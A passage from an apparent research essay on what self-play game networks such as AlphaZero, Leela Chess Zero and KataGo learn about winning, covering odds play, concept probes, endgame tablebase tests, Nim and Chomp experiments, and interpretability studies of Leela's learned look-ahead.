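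Leela's developers later gave its network another output, the moves-left head, which predicts how many half-moves remain in the game (Haque et al., 2021, *Road to Perfection*). The search can use this prediction to choose the quicker of two wins that the value head rates about equally. People expect a strong player to win quickly, but the rules of chess give no credit for it, so the moves-left head, like KataGo's score term, adds a preference that the win condition doesn't contain.

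### Moves that postpone a loss

A losing program also has little to guide its search, because when every move almost certainly loses, the value head rates them all near −1. A human who is behind usually complicates the game and hopes for a mistake. AlphaZero's search doesn't look for such mistakes, because it models the opponent as choosing moves with the same network and search.

AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol in their fourth game is the best-known example of a program playing strangely when it is behind. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote at the time that AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79, when its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo played several moves that commentators considered pointless or harmful.

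Indifference could explain moves like these, but so could the horizon effect. A search looks only a limited distance ahead, so a threat that the opponent must answer can push an unavoidable loss past the point where the search stops. The value head then rates a position in which the loss isn't yet obvious, so the useless threat seems to have helped. According to KataGo's documentation, this problem has affected game programs since the earliest days of computer chess and leads losing programs to make many useless and even self-harming moves. This resembles faul sname's suggestion that search exploits errors in the value network.

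If AlphaGo was indifferent, it had evaluated the position correctly and had no better move by its own standard. If the horizon effect was responsible, it was still playing to win but had misjudged its chances. A single game can't show which explanation is right. AlphaGo had also learned from human games, so its play is an imperfect guide to programs trained only by self-play.

KataGo's developers later added an "optimistic" policy head, trained mainly on positions where the player to move soon did better than the network had predicted. Using it for both sides in the search made KataGo 40 to 90 Elo points stronger. The documentation says nobody knows exactly why, but lists the horizon effect as one possible explanation. A search that looks harder for the opponent's surprising replies should be less likely to treat a loss as avoided when it has only been delayed.

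### Playing against a weaker opponent

The value head predicts the result of a game between two copies of the program, because all its training labels came from such games. In a real game, the opponent may be much weaker. A program in a losing position might have to choose between a quiet move and a trap. Against an equal opponent, the quiet move wins 1% of the time and the trap 0.5%. Against an amateur, the quiet move wins 5% of the time and the trap 40%. A standard program chooses the quiet move even against the amateur, although the trap would give it a far better chance of winning.

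Odds games, in which the stronger side starts with a handicap, make this difference large. The developers of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) launched a bot that gives knight odds on the chess site Lichess, announcing it in *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023). The bot relies on a setting called contempt, which adjusts the predicted chances of a win, draw and loss to assume a weaker opponent. In a forum thread about the bot, *Update on "LeelaKnightOdds"* (2023), chess grandmaster Larry Kaufman gave the contempt setting as 1000, which assumes an advantage of 1,000 Elo points.

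Contempt didn't solve everything. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), regular networks played worse as the developers removed more material, especially when bishops were missing. The network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the pawn weaknesses caused by their absence. This is the developers' impression, and they don't say how often it happened. But it suggests a separate problem. Normal games never start with a bishop missing, so the network had seen few such positions in training.

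The developers then fine-tuned a network on knight-odds games between the original bot and a program that imitated strong human players. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a substantial gain in strength. The extra training changed both the starting positions and the opponent, so the gain could have come from either.

The results suggest that a program trained for ordinary games may leave many winning chances unused. By late 2024, the knight-odds bot played at or above the level of strong grandmasters, according to Leela Chess Zero. In a later blitz challenge, Leela played without its queen against opponents who gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, in which its opponents included several international masters and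 a grandmaster. The organizer then allowed longer games. This isn't a clean comparison with a standard network, because blitz favours a computer and the bot used a network made for rook odds.

In games with a handicap or an unusual komi, KataGo's default settings in *gtp_example.cfg* also treat it as stronger or weaker than its opponent, so that it plays more aggressively or more safely. According to the file, this "greatly improves handicap strength", but it gives no figures. Wu, writing as lightvector on a Go forum, described an earlier version that could play handicap games as the side with more search. Unlike other self-play programs, it no longer began these games by invading all four corners. He guessed that it had learned that those invasions settled too much of the board and made the game easier for a weaker opponent.

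The standard program chooses moves for the best predicted result against a copy of itself, rather than the best chance of winning against its actual opponent. These two goals usually call for similar moves in a level position, because a move that holds up against a very strong player normally works against a weaker one. In a lost position, they can call for completely different moves. Even a player with perfect knowledge of chess or Go would know only that every move loses to correct replies, and would need some idea of the opponent's weaknesses to choose between them. The win condition contains no information about which mistakes an opponent is likely to make, because it only determines who has won a finished game.

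## What has AlphaZero's network learned about winning at chess?

AlphaZero's value head learned only from game results. To predict the winner from a position with thirty pieces on the board, the network had to find features associated with winning. Human players have found and named such features over several centuries, including king safety and mobility (how freely a player's pieces can move). McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for these concepts. Other researchers have checked networks of the same kind against the correct results in endgames and simple games, where a computer can work out the result of every position.

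### Reading human concepts from the network

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, whose evaluation function combines separate scores for features such as material, king safety, mobility and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves for more specific features, like forks and pins.

AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 blocks, and each block produces 16,384 activations. For each concept, the researchers trained a separate probe on every block of many versions of the network saved during training. The probe predicts the concept's value $\hat{c}$ from the activations $z$:

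$$\hat{c} = w^{\top} z + b$$

Training picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimize the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The probe can therefore use only a few activations. It also can't combine them in complicated ways, because it only takes a weighted sum. These limits matter because a more powerful probe might work out the concept for itself. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts the same sum into a probability. The researchers trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions from the same source.

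The board already determines whether someone threatens mate, so the network can't add information about the position. A probe measures how easily a simple formula can read that information. For comparison, the researchers trained some probes on the raw input and others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

A score of 1 means that the probe predicts the concept perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant guess. For yes-or-no concepts, a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8. McGrath and colleagues display these scores in "what-when-where" plots, each of which shows the score for one concept against training time and network block.

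AlphaZero never trained on Stockfish's ratings, but a simple formula can use its activations to recover most of the variation in Stockfish's total score, which is its overall rating of a position. The plot of this formula's accuracy starts with very low scores, which begin to rise substantially after 16,000 training steps and level off at 128,000. From step 64,000 on, the accuracy scores exceed 0.75 after ten blocks of the network. A second training run produced similar plots.

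Concepts close to the win condition also became readable. The score for check rises over the first few blocks. The score for mate threats, meaning that the opponent could give checkmate on the next move, rises through the whole network. McGrath and colleagues show these scores only as plots, but describe the accuracy for mate threats as high. The activations can only contain this information if the network works out some of the opponent's possible moves and their consequences, so the researchers conclude that it looks at least one move ahead without search. (Later studies of Leela used probes to look for moves further in the future.)

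In well-trained networks, Stockfish's scores for material imbalance and threats are easiest to read in an early block and much harder later. The later blocks may use the information and then discard it, or encode it in a way that a linear formula can't recover. A plain difference in piece counts, by contrast, gets easier to read with depth. So the network seems to represent who has more pieces, but not in the way Stockfish scores them.

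### From counting pieces to judging attacks

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value head's output $v$ from the human concepts themselves. They gave each concept $c_i$ a weight $w_i$ and fitted

$$\hat{v} = \tanh\left(\sum_i w_i c_i + b\right)$$

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. When the concepts were just the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled near the piece values that beginners learn after about 128,000 training steps.

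The researchers then predicted the value head's output from six of Stockfish's broader scores, scaled so that their weights were comparable. Material became predictive at 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility only from 32,000. Space, a measure of how much of the board a player controls, became predictive late and had a low weight.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, assessed the same period by looking at 100 random games from each of three matches between successive versions of AlphaZero, before seeing the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 valued pieces only crudely and lost material in bad exchanges. The version from step 32,000 evaluated material well but underrated attacks on its king, and sometimes lost to long-term sacrifices by the version from step 64,000. By step 128,000, the program was much better at evaluating which attacks would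 work, and could accept a sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra material.

The regression can't show whether the network learned a set of gradually improving proxies or an estimate of winning. The same formula fitted to a perfect evaluator, which rated every position by its true result, would also give positive weights to material and king safety, because players with more pieces and safer kings win more often. Proxies and an estimate of winning would rate positions differently only where the usual features are misleading. For example, if a player is a queen ahead but can't avoid checkmate on the next move, a weighted sum dominated by material would rate the position as winning for that player. The probe for mate threats suggests that the network has the information to rate the position correctly, but McGrath and colleagues didn't test whether the value head uses it.

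Kramnik's observations are better evidence that the network's estimate of its chances of winning improved, since a program that only counted pieces wouldn't sacrifice them for a long-term attack. The early reliance on material may have been correct at the time. If early versions couldn't carry out an attack, they presumably won most of their games against each other by capturing more pieces. Once the program learned to attack, king safety would have decided more games.

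Training on game results also leaves some move choices undetermined. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs on the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. At Black's third move, two runs gave a knight move probabilities of 93% and 89%, while the other two gave a pawn move 89% and 86%. The researchers see no major theoretical difference between these replies. Chance therefore seems to have determined which one each network learned.

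### Does the network use what a probe can read?

A probe can identify mate threats accurately by detecting some other feature that usually accompanies them. Testing on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the feature may accompany mate threats there too.

A probe can also fail to detect information that the network has. For example, a network might use different activations to represent whether a queen can be captured on each square. A probe limited to a few activations would then cover only the most common squares.

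Researchers could test whether the network uses a concept by changing the position so that only that concept changes, but this is often impossible. Removing the chance to capture a pinned queen, for example, may put the king in check. Researchers can change the network's activations directly instead, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this may produce a state that never arises in play and make the network's later computations meaningless.

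*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) measures what a network's choice of move depends on, which a probe can't do. Litman studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. He removed the output of each of its 128 attention heads (the parts that pass information between squares) in turn and measured how much the network's score for a particular move changed. For knight forks of the king and queen, the heads that mattered were on average 0.88 layers deeper at a rating of 2500 than at 700. Maia-3 learned to copy human moves, so this is not evidence of what AlphaZero learned about winning.

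McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe was furthest from Stockfish's total score. In 12 of these, the probe rated White higher than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because Stockfish's search plays out exchanges before applying it. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. In these positions, the network's activations probably predict the result better than Stockfish's formula does.

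### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

These probes can find only concepts that humans have already named. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned and humans had not. They represented a concept as a direction $v$ in the space of a layer's activations. They defined the concept by a set of constraints and searched for the direction that satisfied them with the smallest sum of absolute weights. As in the earlier probes, minimising this sum favours directions that involve few activations.

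Some of these concepts describe a single position, while others describe a sequence of positions and should capture the reason for a plan. To find the concepts that describe sequences, Schut and colleagues used both AlphaZero's network and the lines its search explored.

The researchers then filtered the concepts for teachability and novelty. They counted a concept as teachable if another AI agent with no knowledge of it could learn it and use it in a task. To test novelty, they compared the activations produced by AlphaZero's games with those produced by human games, and kept only concepts with information unique to AlphaZero's. The human games covered a wider range of positions, so greater variety in AlphaZero's games can't explain the difference.

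The researchers turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to its first rank to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. According to the researchers, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying examples.

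This test was very small, and it measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than success in games. Still, it suggests that the network has learned useful things about winning that a regression on the standard list of human concepts would miss.

Schut and colleagues also distinguish between the final goal of a plan, which is always the best result, and intermediate goals, such as capturing a particular piece or controlling more of the board. A player who can't calculate to the end of the game needs these intermediate goals. Finding such proxies for winning inside a network is therefore weak evidence that it has the wrong final goal, unless the network keeps pursuing them after they stop leading to a win.

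### The same concepts from shuffled starting positions

Chess960 is a chess variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, which makes memorized openings useless but leaves the win condition unchanged. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used it to study a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays without search. They put its rating at 2750 in ordinary chess, but closer to amateur level in Chess960.

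This network learned from Stockfish's evaluations rather than from game results, so its failures may be better evidence of how networks imitate another program's judgements than of how they learn to win.

Lomasov and colleagues had experts label 240 Chess960 positions with six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre. They trained three kinds of probe on ordinary chess positions and tested them on both ordinary and Chess960 positions. The most accurate kind fell from 83.6% accuracy on ordinary positions to 72.4% on Chess960 for knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away), and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. The paper reports an overall drop of 10–20%, but the drops in its results range from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. The concepts were also harder to read in later layers, much as Stockfish's material and threat scores were in AlphaZero.

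The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns. But the probes had also trained only on ordinary positions, so some of the drop could come from the probes. Probes trained on Chess960 alone did worse for several concepts, but they had only 240 positions to learn from. The fall in playing strength is better evidence that the network's skill depends on familiar starting positions.

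### Leela against perfect endgame play

Endgame tablebases allow a much more direct test. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on more than 20 million endgame positions with three or four pieces, including the kings. They chose positions where a wrong move could change the result, and counted a move as a mistake only if it did. Moves that kept a win therefore counted as correct, even if they delayed it and looked aimless.

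They compared a weak network from early in training with the strongest one in the same series up to May 2021. They tested each network both with its policy head alone and with 400 search passes per move.

| Pieces besides the kings | Positions | Mistakes: weak network | Weak network with search | Strong network | Strong network with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piece against none | 54,031 | 568 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
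| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Total | 20,687,264 | 2,062,448 | 171,949 | 47,586 | 714 |

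The weak network made a mistake in about 10% of positions, and the strong one in 0.23%. With search, the strong network made one mistake in about 29,000 positions. The test covered every legal arrangement of these pieces in which a wrong move could change the result, including many that sensible play would rarely produce. The strong network's low error rate is therefore good evidence that it learned more than a list of familiar positions, at least in very simple endgames.

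In queen-against-rook endings, the search corrected every mistake the policy head made near the end of the game, but missed some made further from it. The policy head also made more mistakes at distances from checkmate that few positions share. Haque and colleagues think a shortage of training examples may be responsible, but they hadn't yet counted how often such positions appeared in Leela's self-play.

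In some positions, the value head's estimate is far from the true result. In one, two king moves win and a third draws. The value head rated the drawing move at 0.91, although its true value was 0, and the winning moves at 0.85 and 0.39. The search needed about 12,000 passes to choose a winning move. In another position, the policy head gave the winning pawn move a slightly higher probability, but searches of up to 1,600 passes chose a drawing king move instead because the value head rated it higher. From 2,700 passes on, the search confirmed the win and chose the pawn move.

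Search can take much longer to correct such errors when there are more pieces on the board. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's policy head gave the first move a probability of 16.5%, yet Leela hadn't found the win after examining more than a million positions. A conventional chess search, which relies less on a network to choose which moves to examine, would typically find the mate almost at once.

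### A game whose winning rule is a short formula

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The nim-sum is the total of the heap sizes when they are written in binary and added without carrying. If it is 0, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win by making it 0.

With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the calculation is

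$$0001 \oplus 0011 \oplus 0101 \oplus 0101 \oplus 1001 = 1011$$

Each digit of the answer is 1 if its column contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, which leaves two counters there and an even number of 1s in every column.

Who is winning in Nim depends on a rule about odd and even numbers, so someone who can't see one of the heaps may know nothing about who is ahead, whereas someone who can see most of a chessboard usually has some idea. Zhou and Riis expected such a rule to be hard for a neural network, so they trained their own version of AlphaZero on Nim, using 50 to 100 search passes per move.

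With five heaps, the value head correctly identified the winner in 90% of positions. With six heaps its accuracy was just over 60%, and with seven it was about 50%, no better than chance. The seven-heap program's rating against its own earlier versions still rose for roughly the first 420 rounds of training, although it hadn't learned to tell in general who was winning.

Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it plays correctly in every legal position. Their five-heap program was closer to a champion than an expert. It gave the winning move a probability of 97.9% in the starting position, but in the example above it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the largest heap, which loses. The value head correctly rated the result of that move at −0.99, but the search still failed to find the winning move,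 which received only about nine of more than four million passes.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the network with a lookup table with a separate entry for each position. With five heaps, the table's move choices were about twice as accurate as the policy head's, while its values were about as accurate as the network's. In a version of Nim where each player had their own heaps, the network learned to play well within ten rounds of training.

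Zhou and Riis conclude that the network's difficulty with odd and even sums was the main problem. The lookup table supports this for the choice of moves, but it was only about 80% accurate, so the training process must have caused some errors too. The second experiment is less convincing because when each player has their own heaps, the best strategy is always to take one counter, which is much easier to learn for reasons unrelated to odd and even numbers. Zhou and Riis also used a small network of their own and acknowledge that they didn't try every reasonable design.

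Most chess positions don't depend on the kind of calculation Nim requires. Zhou and Riis built one that did by arranging pawns to copy a small game of Nim. Leela's policy head gave a losing move a higher probability than the winning one, but its value head scored the winning move much higher, and the search found it after a few passes. The Nim results therefore show what self-play can miss, but they can't be used to estimate how often AlphaZero misjudges ordinary chess positions.

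*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) later proposed giving the network recent positions as well as the current one, which can simplify the calculation. If the nim-sum was 0 before the opponent reduced a heap from 7 to 4, the new nim-sum is $7 \oplus 4 = 3$, whatever the other heaps contain. A player who always restores the nim-sum to 0 can therefore calculate the new one from the changed heap alone.

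Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tried the same remedy in Chomp, a game in which players take turns cutting away part of a rectangular grid, and whoever has to take the corner square loses. It didn't help. On a 9-by-10 board, the standard program chose a correct move in 60.9% of the positions where one existed, and the program given recent positions did so in 48.3%.

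Kong and colleagues also tested the standard method on Connect Four. The program's moves matched those of a perfect solver 78.5% of the time, and it made mistakes in all 60 games. Because the solver's scores favour faster wins, some of the mismatched moves may still have been winning ones. In one game that the researchers show, however, the result under perfect play changed repeatedly between a win, a draw and a loss.

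Adding the solver's best moves to the policy head's training targets improved the results. The program then played all 60 of its Chomp games perfectly on a 10-by-11 board and 34 of 60 on the 9-by-10 board, but still none of 60 in Connect Four. At least in Chomp, the network could learn to play far better than it had from the results of its own games. Its knowledge was incomplete even on the 10-by-11 board, where it chose a correct move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions.

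## Does Leela's network look ahead to a win, and does it then play the winning move?

Probes suggested that AlphaZero's network works out some of the opponent's next moves without search. Forced wins in chess usually take more moves than that, and they often begin with a move that looks bad, such as giving away a knight. A network might find such a move by recognizing a pattern that often goes with winning sacrifices. Or it might use look-ahead, representing later moves and using them to choose the current one.

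In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues tested Leela's network for look-ahead with the search switched off. They count each player's turn as one move, so the first and third moves of a line belong to the player trying to win, and the second is the opponent's reply.

### Puzzles that a weaker network can't solve

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. The positions come from human games, and in each one only one move keeps the player's advantage. Every puzzle includes the best line of play for both sides.

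Many of these puzzles can be solved by recognizing a pattern, so the researchers filtered those out using a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of 10% or less, while Leela's network gave each of them at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which meant the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

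In one position, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate.

The filter favours sacrifices like this one. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there. The filter also removes every puzzle that Leela's network gets wrong, because the researchers could not tell which line the network might be following in those.

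### Replacing the activations on one square

Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and its policy head scores a move using only the final activations on the move's start and end squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves use. If so, the activations on h4, where a later move lands, should affect whether the network plays the knight to g6, even though the knight never goes to h4.

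"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses activation patching to test whether Leela looks ahead. The researchers ran the network once on a puzzle and once on a slightly altered board. Then they ran it on the puzzle again, replacing the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the probability of the right move drops, that square held information the network needed.

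The altered board has to be chosen carefully. An enemy pawn guarding g6 would make the knight move worse for an obvious reason, so the test would detect simple patterns as well as look-ahead. The researchers generated a few hundred alterations of each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but didn't make the small network rate that move much lower. From these they chose the one that changed the small network's output least.

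They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the right move. In layer 10 (of layers 0 to 14), patching the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. They also took the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, except the altered square and the square where the first move ends. This averaged only 0.55, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

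The important square also changes from layer to layer. In early layers it is the square where the two boards differ, in middle layers the square where the third move ends, and in late layers the square where the first move ends. In the example, information seems to move from h4 to g6 before the policy head scores the knight move.

### One number out of 1.5 million

Each of the network's attention heads computes a 64-by-64 table of numbers that set how much information each square takes from every other. When the researchers patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn, head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 entries in its table was the one that sets how much information the end square of the first move takes from the end square of the third.

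The researchers set only that entry to zero, out of about 1.5 million such entries in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5, equivalent to its probability falling from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had much less effect. But in most puzzles, removing the one entry had a smaller effect than this, so the network presumably has other ways to pass the same information.

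Another 78 heads follow the movement of a knight, bishop or rook. A rook head, for example, mostly passes information between squares that are a rook's move apart. These heads could help the network work out what a rook on h4 would attack. To test this, the researchers took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from passing information out of that move's end square, except to the square the piece came from. In 60% of the puzzles with lines longer than three moves, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

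The last test was a probe for the third move itself. It copies the way an attention head compares two squares:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the end squares of the first and third moves, $h_y$ is the set of activations on square $y$, and training fits the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe picked the right square in 92% of held-out puzzles. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random parameters were right in 15%.

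The patching and removal experiments are stronger evidence than the probe, since they change what the network plays. Together the tests are good evidence that the network uses look-ahead in many of these puzzles. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, removing the special entry from L12H12's table had less effect than removing the rest of the table. Most chess positions aren't puzzles, so the tests can't show how much look-ahead contributes to the network's ordinary play.

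### More distant moves and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports similar tests on longer lines. Cruz collected about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, in which the seventh move is the winning player's fourth. Probes could still recover some information about the seventh move, but their accuracy was low and only somewhat better than on a random network. Cruz thinks this is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

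Cruz also sorted puzzles by which moves end on the same square. Head L12H12 mattered most in three-move puzzles where the opponent captures on the square of the first move and the third move goes elsewhere. When all three moves ended on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The fifth move's square mattered a lot in some groups of puzzles and hardly at all in others. The network seems to use several mechanisms for different kinds of tactic rather than one general procedure for calculating moves, although Cruz found signs that it handles the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways.

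Patching the square where an opponent's reply ends had no significant effect in either study unless one of the winning side's moves also ended there, even though probes can read the replies from the activations. This is hard to explain, because calculating a forced win requires working out the replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to need much calculation, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

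Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line. When he corrupted the squares that mattered to one line, the network often switched to the first move of the other. He concludes that the network considers several lines at once. It probably does represent more than one, but the switch is weaker evidence of this than it seems. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, so lowering the probability of the most likely move raises the others, and the second most likely may take its place without the network having compared the two.

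Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, analyzed a newer Leela network called BT4. For each part of every layer, they trained a substitute that reproduces the part's output using only a few active features at a time. Many of these features represent things a chess player would recognize, such as the squares that an enemy rook defends. One feature in the last layer is mostly active when the network's predicted value is above 0.8, meaning that the player to move is probably winning. The researchers suppressed features one at a time and measured the effect on later features and on the probability of a move, and used the results to map the computation behind each candidate move.

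Researchers found that the network's computations for different moves run largely in parallel. Over successive layers, information about each move collects on the move's starting and ending squares. This suggests that the network works on several moves at once, and the policy head then selects the one with the highest score.

Jenner and colleagues count look-ahead as search only if the network compares several lines of play, which they didn't test for. Evidence that a network represents two lines, or computes them in parallel, doesn't show that it compares where they lead and rejects the worse one, as a learned optimizer would have to. No one has worked out exactly how the network looks ahead, either.

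In the position that Lin and colleagues examined most closely, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network can represent moves far ahead, but it ranked this move second, giving it a probability of 28.8% compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7. The researchers traced the mistake to features that put too much weight on the defensive role of a pawn on g2.

### Reading a move from every layer

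Sandmann and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to find the puzzles that Leela's network solves partway through its layers and then gets wrong. Normally, the activations pass through all 15 layers before the policy head turns them into move probabilities. The logit lens instead gives the policy head the activations from an earlier layer, which shows the move the network would play if it stopped there.

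The researchers had to adjust the method for Leela because its layers rescale the activations. They kept the rescaling from the later layers and set everything else those layers contribute to zero.

A policy head trained on the last layer's activations might produce nonsense from earlier ones. To check, the researchers had the 16 versions of the network play a tournament. The version that stopped before the first layer had an Elo rating of 351. Ratings rose to 993 after layer 5, only 1082 after layer 10, and 1670 after layer 13. The full network, which adds only layer 14, was rated 2268. The moves read from early layers are therefore real chess moves, although mostly poor ones.

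The moves favoured after intermediate layers are also often wrong in puzzles that the network goes on to solve. In one such puzzle, the best move is a knight sacrifice that leads to checkmate. After layers 9 and 10, the favoured move was a queen check that loses the queen for nothing. After layer 12, it was a rook move. The full network gave the knight sacrifice a probability of 88%.

### Puzzles the network solves and then gets wrong

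A forgotten puzzle is one that the network solves at some layer but not in its final output. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the full network also gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, which means it could finish the combination even though it didn't start it.

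The filters remove easy puzzles, so these numbers don't mean that the network fails a quarter of the time in general. On 10,000 puzzles that weren't filtered for difficulty, it solved 88.6%. The published percentages imply that roughly 450 of the 10,000 were solved at an earlier layer and then forgotten, and that about 700 were not solved at any layer.

In the filtered set, 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice. The correct first move is a check in 76.9% of them and a capture in 77.9%, but in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Of the lines, 45.6% end in checkmate, about half of them on the player's second turn.

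When the researchers repeated the earlier tests on forgotten puzzles, the results had the same pattern, which suggests that a failure of look-ahead doesn't explain the forgetting. The end square of the third move was again unusually important in the middle layers. Removing the special entry of L12H12 lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, and in 61.6% of puzzles it had a larger effect than removing all the other entries in the table. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than in the earlier tests, as expected when the right move starts with a low probability.

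In many of the forgotten puzzles, the network switches to a wrong move only at the very end. Each layer has an attention part, made up of its heads, and a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. After the attention part of the last layer, 63.4% of forgotten puzzles are still solved, but the final feed-forward part then changes the answer to a wrong move.

The value head rates the correct move above the alternatives in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, but this requires running the network again on the position after each move. The figure therefore doesn't show that the network had already identified the original position as winning in its single pass through it.

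### A forgotten checkmate in two

In one of the forgotten mates in two, Black starts by capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. The full network moves the queen back to c8 instead. The logit lens gives these probabilities:

| Reading taken after | Queen takes on f1 (forces mate) | The queen's three other captures | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 52.3% | 0.02% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 43.9% | 0.02% |
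| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 29.8% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 5.9% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 16.1% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 5.8% | 0.6% | 37.0% |

The network already ranks the right move first after layer 0, but that can't be the result of much calculation. At that point it gives 98% of the probability to the queen's four captures, three of which lose. It seems to have started with a simple preference for captures and ranked the right one first by chance.

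In layer 12, the mating capture's probability rises to 88% and the other captures nearly disappear, so the network now distinguishes between moves that look alike. The last two layers then move most of the probability to quiet moves, leaving the mating capture with 5.8%. Removing the special entry in L12H12, a head in layer 12, cuts that to 1.0%, so even this remainder depends partly on look-ahead.

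The value head also misjudges the original position, giving Black a 96.0% chance of losing although Black can force mate. It gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning only after the capture. After the queen retreats to c8, it correctly gives Black a 98.9% chance of losing.

A search would correct this mistake almost at once. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the constant in the search formula is 1.5 and that an unvisited move counts as a draw. (Leela's actual settings are somewhat different.) The first three visits go to the three moves with the highest policy probabilities, and the value head rates all of them at about −0.99. The scores are then

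$$\text{capture} = 0 + 1.5 \times 0.058 \times \sqrt{3} = 0.15 \qquad\qquad \text{retreat} = -0.986 + 1.5 \times 0.370 \times \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2} = -0.50$$

The search first tries the capture on its fourth visit. The value head rates it at 0.998, and the search gives it nearly all of the next visits. In the earlier example, where the network underrated a mate, the search took 97 visits to try the mating move because another move looked good. Here every other move loses, so the search tries the capture sooner.

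### Does a preference for safe moves cause the mistakes?

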